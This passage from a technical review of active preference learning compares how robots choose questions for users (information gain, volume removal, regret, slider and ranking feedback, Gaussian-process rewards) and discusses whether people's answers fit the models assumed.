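Which question is better for the user depends on the same assumption. Suppose the robot asks one more question and then drives the route with the lowest expected cost. For a logistic user with independent errors, repeating "A or B" lowers that cost by 0.13 minutes on average, and asking about B and C lowers it by 0.01. For a user with a fixed error rate, repeating "A or B" lowers it by 0.05 minutes and asking about B and C by 0.24. So regret is not always the better criterion for improving the robot's behaviour, because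 it measures how plausible and costly a mistake is, but not whether the user's answer would help avoid it.

Like volume removal, the belief-weighted formula can favour a pair of identical routes if applied literally. Two identical routes have a regret ratio of 1 in each direction, so after the answer "B", showing route B twice would score 0.59 × 0.59 × 2, or about 0.69, more than any real question. The robot has to exclude identical routes or subtract 1 from each ratio. With the subtraction, the pair B and C still scores highest, but only by 0.037 to 0.025 over A and B. In their driving experiments, Wilde and colleagues use a reward-based definition of regret that gives identical trajectories a score of zero.

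### What greedy selection guarantees

A greedy rule can do badly if some questions are useful only in combination. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, rule this out using adaptive submodularity, the property that a question's expected benefit cannot increase as more answers come in.

Volume removal has this property, so according to Bıyık and Sadigh, a greedy robot removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best possible strategy if it asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions. It removes at least 63% as much with the same number of questions, and at least 90% with 2.3 times as many. The proof assumes that users answer exactly as the logistic model predicts. It also ignores errors from sampling weights and trajectories, and from an optimiser that may miss the best query.

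Even when all of this holds, the guarantee is only about volume, which a robot can remove without learning anything. If it shows ten pairs of identical trajectories, it halves the volume each time and removes 99.9% of it. Bıyık and colleagues themselves say in their 2020 journal article that the result is little indication of how well the robot learns.

*Asking Easy Questions* stated the same guarantee for information gain. The journal article drops the claim because information gain lacks the adaptive property. Its benefits shrink on average for a series of questions fixed in advance, but a surprising answer can leave the robot less certain than before, which makes the next question more informative.

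Wilde and colleagues show that their rule for equivalence regions is adaptive submodular if both routes in a query are new. But their robot keeps the current route as one of the two options, and they prove only that this version eventually finds the best path. They call maximum regret a heuristic.

Golovin and colleagues show that choosing questions by how many sets of weights they exclude can waste many questions when only the route matters. If 100 sets of weights are equally likely, 99 of them lead to the same route, and each of 100 questions confirms or excludes a different set, then a single question about the odd one out settles the route. A rule that counts excluded sets scores all 100 questions equally and may need about 50 of them on average. Measuring information about the route instead of the weights doesn't solve the problem in general, since they found cases where that rule also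 needs far more questions than the best strategy.

Golovin and colleagues link every two candidates that lead to different outcomes, weight each link by the product of the two probabilities, and ask the question expected to remove the most total weight. In the example above, this is the question about the odd candidate. The expected number of questions is at most 2·ln(1/p) + 1 times the minimum, where p is the probability of the least likely candidate. For 100 equally likely candidates, that is about 10 times the minimum. Belief-weighted regret multiplies the same product by how bad the mistake would be, and is based on the single worst pair instead of the sum over all links.

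### When to stop asking

The robot can also use information gain to decide when to end the session. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the information gain. The robot stops when the result is negative for every question.

In the proof, shrinking benefits mean that each question in a series contributes at most as much information as it would if the robot asked it now, so its net value is no higher than that of the best question available now. If the best question's net value is negative, so is the total for the series. In the three-route example, a robot that subtracts 0.3 bits from each question's value would ask about A and B, gain 0.52 bits, and stop, because no second question would yield more than 0.29 bits.

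The argument holds for a series of questions fixed in advance. A robot that picks its second question after hearing the first answer can sometimes do better, which is also why information gain lost its guarantee. Someone also has to set a value in bits on the user's time. In simulations, the researchers chose this value so that the robot would stop asking at about the point where learning levelled off for 100 simulated users. They then tested it on 100 others, and the robot stopped close to the best moment in all four tasks. Because the rule measures information about the weights, it can keep a robot asking questions after the answers have stopped changing its route.

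### Weight error and path error

How the rules compare depends on what one measures. The usual measure in this field is alignment, as in the DemPref simulations. Wilde and colleagues turn it into a weight error between 0 and 1 and set a path error beside it:

weight error = ½ × (1 − alignment)

path error = c(learned path, true weights) / (lowest possible cost under the true weights) − 1

Weight error and path error can rank estimates differently, even in the three-route example. Suppose the user's w is 1.5 and the robot learns 2.1. The weight error is only 0.005, but the robot drives B instead of C, so the path error is 5.9%. If the user's w is 3 and the robot learns 30, the weight error is four times as large, but the path error is zero.

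Path error also has a weakness, because it depends on the situation in which it is measured. Weight error is the same in every situation, and if it is exactly zero, the robot will plan well in all of them. To find out which error predicts better in practice, Wilde and colleagues generated 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated users. They computed both errors in one driving scene, and the path error in five others where the second car started from a different position.

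| Task | Correlation of training path error with test path error | Correlation of training weight error with test path error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving, more features | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot, 19 features | none | none |

For driving, the path error is clearly the better predictor, although the test scenes were similar to the training scene. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted anything. Most of its features record whether it passes through a particular area of the map, so a good route from one dock gives no information about areas far from that route.

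### How the rules compare in tests

The evidence against volume removal is strong. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users in each of four tasks, and information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal in all four. They then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 people for a real Fetch robot arm. Everyone answered 30 questions, 15 from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each one.

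Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that people said they couldn't tell apart. In the two simulated tasks, participants watched the best trajectory under each set of learned weights and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05). The researchers left out this comparison for the real arm because planning its trajectories would have taken too long.

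Equivalence regions also did better than volume removal, though only with simulated users on maps with 26 to 52 rules. After 30 questions, the robot had identified the right route in 70% of 180 trials with equivalence regions, compared with 40% with volume removal, even though the users followed the choice model that volume removal assumes. When the users instead gave wrong answers at a fixed rate of 20%, the figures fell to 42% and 20%.

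The results for information gain and maximum regret are closer. Wilde and colleagues ran each of three experiments 200 times, with ten questions per run. On the driving task with four features, information gain reached a lower weight error, but the paths were about equally good overall. Regret had the lower path error from the second question to the eighth, and information gain's was slightly lower for the last two.

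With more features, regret did better. On the extended driving task, information gain started well but made little progress after the sixth question, while three quarters of the regret runs were close to the best path by the eighth. The difference was largest for the mobile robot. Regret found the best route in nearly all runs after five questions, while information gain still had an average path error of about 0.15 after eight, even though both rules estimated the weights equally poorly.

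The mobile-robot result is less surprising given that the robot had only 5 to 32 candidate routes for each delivery. Five reliable answers are enough to single out one route from 32, and the simulated users answered correctly 99% of the time. The result still shows how many unnecessary questions a robot can ask when it tries to learn 19 weights but has only a few routes to choose from.

The questions chosen using regret were also easier on the four-feature task. The simulated users had an average probability of 0.94 of answering correctly, compared with 0.84 for information gain, although only information gain takes the user's uncertainty into account. On the extended task the figures were 0.96 and 0.92. Choosing questions to find high-cost mistakes automatically avoids pairs of behaviours that the user would find almost equally good. Information gain includes such pairs when they are the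 best way to refine the weights, which happens more often late in a session.

Members of both groups later worked together on *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), in which users show on a slider how strongly they prefer one option. The paper compares the rules again on a driving task with ten features. This time both rules selected from the same 200 trajectories, each the best for some set of weights. The table shows the results after 20 questions with ordinary choices and an "About Equal" option.

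| Rule | Alignment | Reward, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Random questions | 0.64 | 0.94 |

Choosing questions by information gain led to better weights than choosing them by regret, but the resulting behaviour was equally good. Regret no longer had the advantage seen in the earlier driving experiments, perhaps because the session was longer or because regret was defined slightly differently. Even with random questions, the car achieved 94% of the possible reward, so the choice of rule had little effect on how well it drove in this task.

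In the same paper, 18 people taught a Fetch robot to serve a drink, answering ten slider questions per method. Choosing questions by information gain led to better predictions of their later answers than choosing them at random (p < 0.001), and they rated the final trajectory somewhat higher (p ≈ 0.05). Neither this study nor the 2020 paper tested maximum regret with people. That is a serious gap, because the claim that its questions are easier rests on simulated users who find a choice easy whenever the costs are far apart. A person watching two long routes that differ in six ways may find the choice hard even then. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) still describes information gain as the standard rule for preference learning.

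The set of candidate trajectories can matter as much as the rule for choosing among them. When Wilde and colleagues used information gain to choose among random paths for the mobile robot, it performed very poorly, so they gave it the same planned routes that the regret method used. Random paths through a factory are mostly bad, and comparing two bad routes provides little information about the good ones. A system can also construct its options from scratch. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), which tunes the controller of a small wheeled robot, constructed queries worked best in every experiment, though selecting from sampled candidates sometimes came close. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) selects from a fixed set but adds a bonus for trajectories that differ from each other.

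### Choosing questions for the behaviour they lead to

Maximum regret needs a planner that can find the best trajectory for any weights, which is a lot to ask for a car or an arm with many joints. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, keep the aim of learning about behaviour but remove this requirement. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how alike two sets of weights are in the respect that matters, for example whether they rank a set of trajectories in the same way. The robot then picks the question with the highest value of

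sum over answers q of [average over w and w′ of P(q | w)·P(q | w′)·f(w, w′)] / [average over w of P(q | w)]

Both averages are taken over the current belief. The formula gives the expected similarity of two sets of weights drawn from the belief updated by the answer. Once all plausible weights agree in the chosen respect, further questions gain nothing, even if the weights are still far apart. Information gain is the special case in which f is the logarithm of the updated belief in w. Greedy selection has a guarantee only when f makes the whole score adaptive submodular, and Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the common rules in this field don't meet that condition.

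Unlike regret, this formula accounts for how the user is likely to answer. For the second question in the three-route example, f can be minus the minutes lost when the robot plans for w and the user has w′. The average loss before the question is 0.55 minutes. Repeating "A or B" would lower it to 0.34, but asking "B or C" would lower it only to about 0.48. So a rule based only on behaviour picks the same question as information gain here, as long as the logistic model is right and errors are independent.

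Ellis and colleagues tested their rule on artificial data with 15 features, on a simulated arm that feeds a patient, and on comments from an online forum. In each test, the robot or program learned in one setting and then scored behaviour in another. Their rule beat information gain on all three, by up to 85%. Part of this advantage comes from extra knowledge, because f can include examples from the new setting and ordinary information gain does not use them. Simulated users again gave the answers, and about 95% of their choices agreed with their reward function.

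*Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, 2026) objects that users may answer many questions chosen by information gain without seeing the robot improve. Information gain favours pairs that the robot currently rates as equally good, because the robot can't predict which one the user will pick. The two behaviours can differ in obvious ways and still both be mediocre. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that keeps generating new trajectories around the ones the user liked, shows better behaviour over time, but its options soon become hard to tell apart.

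Dennler combines the two, taking candidates from the search and using information gain to keep them distinguishable. People used the combined method to teach a JACO2 arm to hand over objects and to teach Blossom, a small social robot, to make expressive gestures. In both tasks, the method learned their preferences while the trajectories it showed them improved.

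## Whether people can answer the questions reliably

A well-chosen question helps only if the answer reflects what the user wants. On the optimistic view, users choose by a stable cost function and sometimes pick the worse option by mistake, mostly when the two options are nearly equal. The logistic model describes this behaviour. Such a user's mistakes average out over many answers, and the robot can prevent many of them by showing options that clearly differ.

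On the sceptical view, people may answer carefully and consistently but judge something other than the cost the robot is modelling. Clearer options would not fix this, and more answers would only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong weights.

### What people judge in a short clip

The best evidence for the sceptical view comes from clips that stop before the robot has finished its task. Most researchers assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where each clip leaves the robot. In one of their examples, the first clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet, so the usual model predicts that people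 will prefer the first clip.

The usual model is the logistic formula with β set to 1, which depends on c(P) − c(Q), the difference in cost between the two clips. Knox and colleagues replace the cost of each clip with its regret:

probability of picking P over Q = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(P) − regret(Q)))

regret(P) = c(P) + V(end of P) − V(start of P)

V is the lowest cost of finishing the task from a given point. Regret here is the extra cost that a clip's decisions add to the whole task, so a clip of flawless decisions has zero regret. When chance affects the outcome, the formula uses each action's expected cost, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

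The two models agree if both clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task, and involve no chance. V is then zero at the end of both clips, and the starting values cancel. The dispute therefore matters when a robot shows clips of a few seconds of driving, rather than complete routes for the same delivery.

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

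Each model's score is its average loss, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to a person's actual answer. Guessing would score 0.69. Summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 54% and 57%. Regret is the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well. Some of the loss was unavoidable because people could also answer "same", and neither model can beat guessing on those answers.

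Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed (correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001), which summed reward can't explain.

The choice of model mattered most when there were few answers. With about 180 answers or more, the regret model and the summed-reward model both always led to near-optimal driving. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often, although at 18 the difference in driving performance was not significant. Most active preference learning sessions collect about that few answers. The researchers also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the summed-reward model's results. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced worse driving than random moves.

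### Why more answers may not help

Suppose the delivery robot shows two one-minute clips that start at the same dock. In clip P, it drives ten metres through the pedestrian area and ends four minutes from its goal. In clip Q, it sets off around the perimeter and ends seven minutes from its goal. The user has w = 1.5, so they would accept 1.5 extra minutes to avoid driving those ten metres among pedestrians.

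With the rest of the trip included, P costs 1 + 1.5 + 4 = 6.5 and Q costs 1 + 7 = 8. A user who judges by regret picks P 82% of the time. But a robot that assumes summed cost counts only what happens in the clips, which is 1 + w for P and 1 for Q. It can fit the 82% only with w = −1.5, which would mean that the user likes having robots among pedestrians.

| Independent answers | Robot's estimate of w | Typical error around that estimate |
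|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 0.03 |

With that weight, the robot in the three-route example drives route A, which runs furthest among pedestrians, although this user's best route is C. If the robot allows only weights of zero or more, it infers a weight of zero and still drives A. It has learned how good each decision was for the trip and treated that as the cost of the driving itself. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. If both clips ran to the goal, the robot would compare 5 + w with 8, and the same 82% would give the correct weight of 1.5.

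Short clips can leave the reward ambiguous even when people do judge by summed reward. Knox and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no choice between clips of equal length, because both totals change by the same amount. People would therefore give the same answers for a van that loses $1 per move as for one that gains $1 per move, but the second van earns most by never arriving. For the delivery robot, clips of equal length therefore provide no information about the weight on time. The engineer can set that weight beforehand or show complete routes of different lengths. If people instead judge by regret, unlimited answers about every possible pair determine which behaviour is best.

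### Teaching people to fit the model

The same group also tried to steer people towards judging by summed reward or by regret, again using the van game (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*). The table shows whether answers moved towards the intended model, compared with a control group.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards summed reward | Towards regret |
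|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's score | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate the score | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Showing people the scores is impossible in practice, since it requires the reward function that the robot is trying to learn. Training people is possible but tiring. Those who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game reported more trouble concentrating than those who learned to add up rewards. The regret group also had less room to improve, because untrained people already judged largely by regret. In the second game, the untrained group's choices fitted the regret model better than the trained group's choices fitted the summed-reward model.

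Rewording the question takes no extra effort from the user. The researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The effects were small and hard to control. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, one new wording significantly shifted answers towards a model other than the one the researchers intended.

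The p-values are probably too optimistic, because the tests treat each answer as independent even though each person gave dozens. Training people to judge by summed reward made their answers fit that model better, but the reward functions learned from those answers led to worse driving than the ones learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed reward leaves out. If a robot can show complete trajectories, doing so seems easier than retraining its users.

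### Rankings, sliders and reasons

Richer answers can reduce the number of questions, but each kind requires more from the user. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* covers several kinds, including rankings and sliders.

The usual model treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the user picks the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. In the three-route example with β = 1, ranking all three routes is expected to remove 0.64 bits of uncertainty about w, while the best question about a pair removes 0.52. The user has to watch 50% more routes to give about 22% more information. Ranking also doesn't reduce systematic error, because someone who judges routes by regret will also rank them by regret.

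A slider lets users show how strongly they prefer one option. Wilde and colleagues model an error-free user's slider position as

[c(Q, w) − c(P, w)] / (α·δ(w)), limited to the range from −1 to 1

where 1 is a strong preference for P. Here δ(w) is the largest difference in cost between any two available trajectories, and α is the fraction of that difference at which the user pushes the slider all the way. For noisy users, they add a random error that follows a bell curve.

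In the three-route example, for a user with w = 1.5, B's cost is 0.5 lower than A's, and the largest cost difference between any two routes is 1. If α is 1, the user moves the slider halfway towards B, and the robot can infer that w is exactly 1.5. If the user could only pick B, the robot could infer only that w is at least 4/3.

But a more emphatic user with α = 0.5 and the same w pushes the slider all the way. A robot that assumes α = 1 would conclude that w is at least 2 and drive route B instead of C. To avoid this, Wilde and colleagues have the robot learn α along with the weights. They prove that with error-free users, the worst-case error after a given set of questions is never larger with sliders than with choices. Their driving simulation and two user studies also favoured sliders. However, as with numerical ratings, the user has to use the slider consistently for the whole session.

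The robot can also ask which feature decided the choice. If a user prefers a slower route that avoids both pedestrians and gravel, the robot can't tell from the choice which of the two mattered, but the user can say so in one word. If the route avoids only pedestrians, the reason is obvious and asking wastes the user's time. This method also assumes that people know why they chose as they did.

### Language models that look for answerable questions

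*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024) combines users' choices with instructions and reasons in ordinary language. The system starts from a request such as "I prefer routes that are safe and scenic". A language model proposes weights for named features, including safety, scenery and time, and the user's choices then refine those weights. Users can add a reason to any answer or say that a question was too hard.

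The system uses those complaints to choose later questions. It ranks the candidate pairs by a measure of uncertainty, then goes down the list and asks a language model whether this user could answer each one. It shows the first pair that passes, or the top-ranked pair if none of those it checks pass.

In simulated route planning, this raised the share of answerable questions from 43% to 58%. Of 100 questions from the top of the list, about 43 were answerable. The language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) approved 72% of the answerable questions, or 31, and 38% of the rest, or 22. So 31 of the 53 approved questions, about 58%, were answerable.

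However, about 64% of all possible questions were answerable, so picking them at random would have done slightly better on this measure. The system's selection rule is probably part of the reason. It scores each pair by

average over w of [1 − max(probability of picking P given w, probability of picking Q given w)]

This score is highest when the user would be guessing regardless of their weights, so, like volume removal, it favours questions with identical options. Information gain avoids this. The language model may therefore be correcting a problem that a better rule would have avoided, and it's unclear how much it would help if information gain chose the questions.

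In a second simulation, with a household robot, only about 20% of the selected questions were answerable. Screening the questions added only two or three answers in 30 questions.

Instructions and reasons seemed to help more. After five answers in the household simulation, the system predicted 92% of new choices correctly when it used a small Mistral model, compared with 82% for a method that used choices alone. With GPT-4o-mini, it predicted only 83% correctly, and the excess cost of the learned behaviour was almost three times that of the choices-only method, because GPT-4o-mini had badly misread some instructions. These models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer such errors.

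Mahmud and colleagues simulated all the users. A program marked a question as unanswerable when the two trajectories were too similar in the features that mattered most to the simulated user. This matches the optimistic view, in which similarity makes a choice hard. A person might also struggle to choose between two very different routes, one scenic and one fast, but the simulation doesn't include that difficulty.

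### How users experience the teaching

Dennler's CMA-ES-IG combines evolutionary search with information gain and is meant to let users see the robot improve as they teach it.

1. Draw many candidates from a bell curve over the features, centred on the current best guess.
2. Sort them into as many clusters as the user will rank, and show the trajectory at the centre of each cluster.
3. Have the user rank those trajectories.
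4. Update the belief about the weights, and shift the bell curve towards the trajectories the user ranked highest.

In one experiment, 100 simulated users each ranked four trajectories 30 times. With four features, information gain learned the weights better. Its alignment averaged 0.93 over the session, compared with 0.88 for CMA-ES-IG. With 32 features, CMA-ES-IG had the higher average, 0.52 compared with 0.37. It also generated its questions in about 5 milliseconds, while information gain took more than 6 seconds. CMA-ES-IG showed users better trajectories on average, regardless of the number of features.

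Fourteen people then taught the two real robots. The JACO arm handed them a marker, a cup or a spoon, and Blossom made happy, sad or angry gestures. For each robot, everyone used three methods in random order, without knowing the methods' names, and ranked three trajectories at a time. They could ask to see the robot's current best guess and could keep a favourite on screen, an option the researchers had added after a pilot study.

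| Method | Perceived adaptation (0 to 8) | Ease of use (0 to 8) | Preference (0 = last, 2 = first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES-IG | 5.18 | 5.50 | 1.48 |
| CMA-ES, the search alone | 4.69 | 4.87 | 0.89 |
| Information gain | 4.48 | 5.13 | 0.63 |

Participants rated CMA-ES-IG as more adaptive than information gain (p = 0.009) and easier to use than the search alone (p = 0.016). They also preferred it to both (p = 0.009 and 0.022). Its ease-of-use ratings did not differ significantly from those for information gain, so visible improvement probably explains much of the preference.

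The method people liked best may not have learned their preferences best. The arm had four features and Blossom six, a range in which information gain did well in the simulations. Its alignment was also 0.01 to 0.05 higher in all four further simulated tasks, which included driving and designing a robot's face. The study with participants measured only their impressions and which method they preferred, so it can't show which method learned their preferences better. The participants were also all university students, while assistive robots like these are mainly for people with limited mobility.

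### Teaching a preference that someone else chose

Dennler's participants taught the robots what they wanted, but in many studies the experimenters assign the preference. Merker and colleagues told their participants the objectives and showed them three trajectories that were good by the reward function the robot was supposed to learn. In both studies with the van game, the experimenters taught people its payoffs in advance.

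Researchers assign participants a cost function so that they have a correct answer to compare the learned weights with. The resulting scores measure how well people can convey an assigned cost function. Someone teaching their own preference may not have decided how much they mind the robot passing their laptop, and may change their mind after seeing a few examples. Participants with assigned preferences avoid that difficulty, but they have to remember and apply priorities they may not share. These studies could therefore make people look either more or less reliable than they would be when teaching a robot their own preferences.

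The instructions and practice may also have influenced the comparison between summed reward and regret. Knox and colleagues told people that the goal was to maximise the van's earnings and had them practise driving it. People who have just practised reaching a destination are likely to notice whether a clip brings the van closer to it, which could favour the regret model. Someone watching an unfamiliar robot for the first time might pay more attention to what happens in the clip itself.

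Researchers can instead let people teach the robot their own preferences, holding back some of the answers to test whether the robot can predict them. Wilde and colleagues did this in their slider study with the drink-serving robot. This test still can't detect a systematic error, because someone who judges short clips by the wrong standard will do so in the held-back questions too. Asking people to judge the robot's complete behaviour on a real task would be a better test.

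### Showing only safe behaviour

Some trajectories that would make useful questions are too dangerous to show on a real robot. If a safety filter removes them, the user compares only acceptable behaviours. Merker and colleagues give this as a reason for showing participants simulated trajectories. They write that reward models calibrated on filtered data give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

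Their source for that claim is Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, who tested something different. They checked how often three reward models that score videos of robots ranked pairs of attempts in the same order as human evaluators. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs when the robot picked up and placed objects, but on only 52% to 62% when it used tools, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models kept raising its reward.

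Tian and colleagues blame a lack of failures in the training data. To support this, they gave one of the models examples of failed attempts. Written descriptions barely helped, but adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a score for each moment of the failure improved it by about 10% on the hardest ones. This is reasonable evidence that such models need examples of bad behaviour. But none of the three learned a weighted sum from a user's choices, and the researchers never compared filtered with unfiltered questions.

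When the cost function is a weighted sum, and both it and the choice model are right, filtering out dangerous options slows learning but doesn't bias it, because each answer is still valid evidence about the pair the user saw. Bias appears when the cost function has the wrong shape. Suppose a user doesn't care how far away a robot passes as long as it stays at least a metre from them, but strongly objects to anything closer. If the filter removes every trajectory that comes within a metre, the user's answers won't depend on distance, and the robot will learn a weight near zero. This does no harm while the filter is on, but if someone copies the weights to a robot with a looser filter, its planner will treat passing at 20 centimetres as no worse than passing at two metres.

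Showing behaviours in simulation lets people reject dangerous ones without anyone getting hurt. But someone watching an animated arm on a screen might accept it passing closer to a person than they would if they were standing next to a real one.

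## Whether the cost function can express what people want

In a weighted sum, every metre of distance changes the cost by the same amount, so the sum can't represent a user who objects only to robots that pass within a metre. Researchers accept this limitation because estimating a few weights takes few answers, and because people can read the weights afterwards.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

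Suppose a user wants the delivery robot to drive at about 1 metre per second, because it blocks the corridor at 0.5 and alarms people at 1.5. If speed is the robot's only feature, its cost function is w × speed. When the user picks 1.0 over 0.5, the robot infers that w is at most zero, because the faster option can't have a higher cost. When the user picks 1.0 over 1.5, it infers that w is at least zero. Only w = 0 fits both answers, and it gives every speed the same cost.

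The logistic model doesn't help, because its most probable weight is also zero, and the probability concentrates further around zero each time the user repeats the two answers. The user has been consistent, but the inferred weight implies that they don't care about speed.

An engineer can let the cost function express a preference for a moderate speed by adding the square of the speed as a second feature. With a weight of −2 on speed and 1 on its square, the cost is lowest at exactly 1 metre per second, and other weights can move the lowest point to a different speed. Katz and colleagues used a less flexible version in simulated driving, a feature that penalises the squared difference from a speed of 1. This fixes the ideal speed in advance, so a user who prefers 0.8 can't teach the car that preference.

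Interactions between features cause a similar problem. A user may want the robot to move fast in an empty corridor and slowly near people, but separate terms for speed and distance add the same cost for extra speed in both places. The cost function needs another feature, such as speed multiplied by closeness to people. Adding every square and every product of two features turns 4 features into 14, and 19 into 209, and the robot has to learn a weight for each.

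The cost function can't account for something the robot doesn't measure, such as the noise its wheels make outside an office. Merker and colleagues assume a set of candidate features, which could come from an engineer, a learning program or a language model given a description of the task.

### A belief over whole functions

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* replaces the weighted sum with an unknown function of the features. The robot's belief is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. A formula called a kernel determines how closely the rewards of two trajectories are related:

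k(P, Q) = exp(−θ × squared distance between the features of P and Q)

Trajectories with similar features probably have similar rewards, and a larger θ makes the relation fade faster with distance. Learning then works as follows.

1. The engineer chooses the features and the kernel, and sets the reward of one reference point to zero. Without a reference point, adding a constant to every reward would change none of the user's choices.
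2. The user picks one of two trajectories, and the robot interprets the answer through the probit choice model.
3. The robot finds the most probable rewards for all the trajectories shown so far. The exact belief has no convenient formula, so the robot approximates it with a bell curve around those rewards.
4. From this curve it calculates the expected reward of any other trajectory, and how uncertain that reward is.
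5. It asks about the pair with the highest information gain.

Information gain is harder to compute for a Gaussian process than for a weighted sum. With a weighted sum, one sampled set of weights gives the reward of every trajectory, whereas a Gaussian process would need many new samples for each trajectory. The researchers therefore derived a formula that uses only the expected rewards of the two options and the uncertainty about their difference.

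The table shows both models applied to the two answers about speed, with θ = 4 and a probit user with √2·σ = 1. It omits the reference point for simplicity.

| Speed (m/s) | Expected reward, weighted sum | Expected reward, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.00 |

After two answers, the Gaussian process's reward estimate is already highest at 1 metre per second. The estimate is also higher at 3.0 than at 1.5, which is surely wrong. The user has answered no questions about speeds near 3.0, so the estimate there is still zero, its starting value, with nearly all of its initial uncertainty. A planner that used only the estimate, without its uncertainty, could choose 3.0 over a speed the user had rejected.

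A Gaussian process's uncertainty is also useful. When a safety filter hides all close passes from users, the cost estimates for those passes stay uncertain because users have given no answers about similar behaviour.

### Mini-golf with two features

The researchers first tested the method with simulated users in driving and in a task where a robot knocks a falling capsule into a basket. When the true reward contained squares and products of features, the Gaussian process predicted choices better than the weighted-sum model, whose accuracy varied greatly from run to run. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the weighted-sum model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually caught up.

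Ten people then taught a Fetch robot to play a kind of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or where the targets were, and its only features were the speed and angle of the shot. Everyone answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions, and then rated the shot each method selected as best.

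| Method | Test answers predicted | Rating of the best shot (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, information gain | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Weighted sum, information gain | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with information gain was significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05). The weighted sum failed because its best shot always has an extreme speed and angle, so that shot can never be aimed at a target in the middle. The weighted sum also kept producing questions about shots at the edges of the robot's range, some of which missed the area with the targets.

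The task was particularly hard for a weighted sum because most of the targets weren't in a corner. The study shows that a robot fails when its cost function can't express the preference, but it doesn't show how often people have such preferences about real robots. It also used only two features, which avoided the main weakness of Gaussian processes, the heavy computation they require when there are many features. Someone still has to design the features.

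People also no longer have a short list of weights to inspect. They could plot the learned reward for mini-golf against speed and angle, but a reward that depends on eight features is much harder to picture.

### Adding one learned feature

Katz and colleagues kept the weighted sum of features and added one that a neural network learns from the user's answers. Their four hand-designed features for simulated driving covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding the other car. In earlier work with similar features, the learned rewards had produced almost the same driving for everyone.

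The researchers recruited 15 people with driving licences and asked each of them 100 questions. Choosing questions by information gain had produced some bizarre ones, such as a choice between a car that crashes repeatedly and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. The researchers therefore looked for two plausible sets of weights that were far apart, and showed the best trajectory for each.

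After the user had answered the questions, they trained a small network to compute a fifth feature, a number between −1 and 1, from the car's position across the road, its distance from the other car, its heading and its speed. They adjusted the network and the weights to predict 70 of the user's answers, and used the other 30 to select the best of 40 training runs.

On 75 new questions, the extra feature improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 people. The cars also drove differently for different users. The network didn't improve accuracy for the remaining person, whose answers the hand-made features already predicted best, and the resulting trajectory wasn't safe.

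That failure isn't surprising, because the network has about 600 adjustable numbers and was trained on 70 answers. The researchers could at least plot the new feature to see what the network had learned. For one user, the feature favoured driving straight ahead in the lane to the left of the other car. It scored positions in front of and behind that car equally, because the network received only the distance between the cars. When the researchers added an input that distinguished front from behind, the feature showed that this user preferred to be in front.

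The method doesn't yet make full use of active questioning. The robot chose all 100 questions using the hand-made features, before the network existed, so it couldn't ask about anything those features didn't capture. Katz and colleagues suggest alternating between asking questions and learning features.

### Features from other people's browsing

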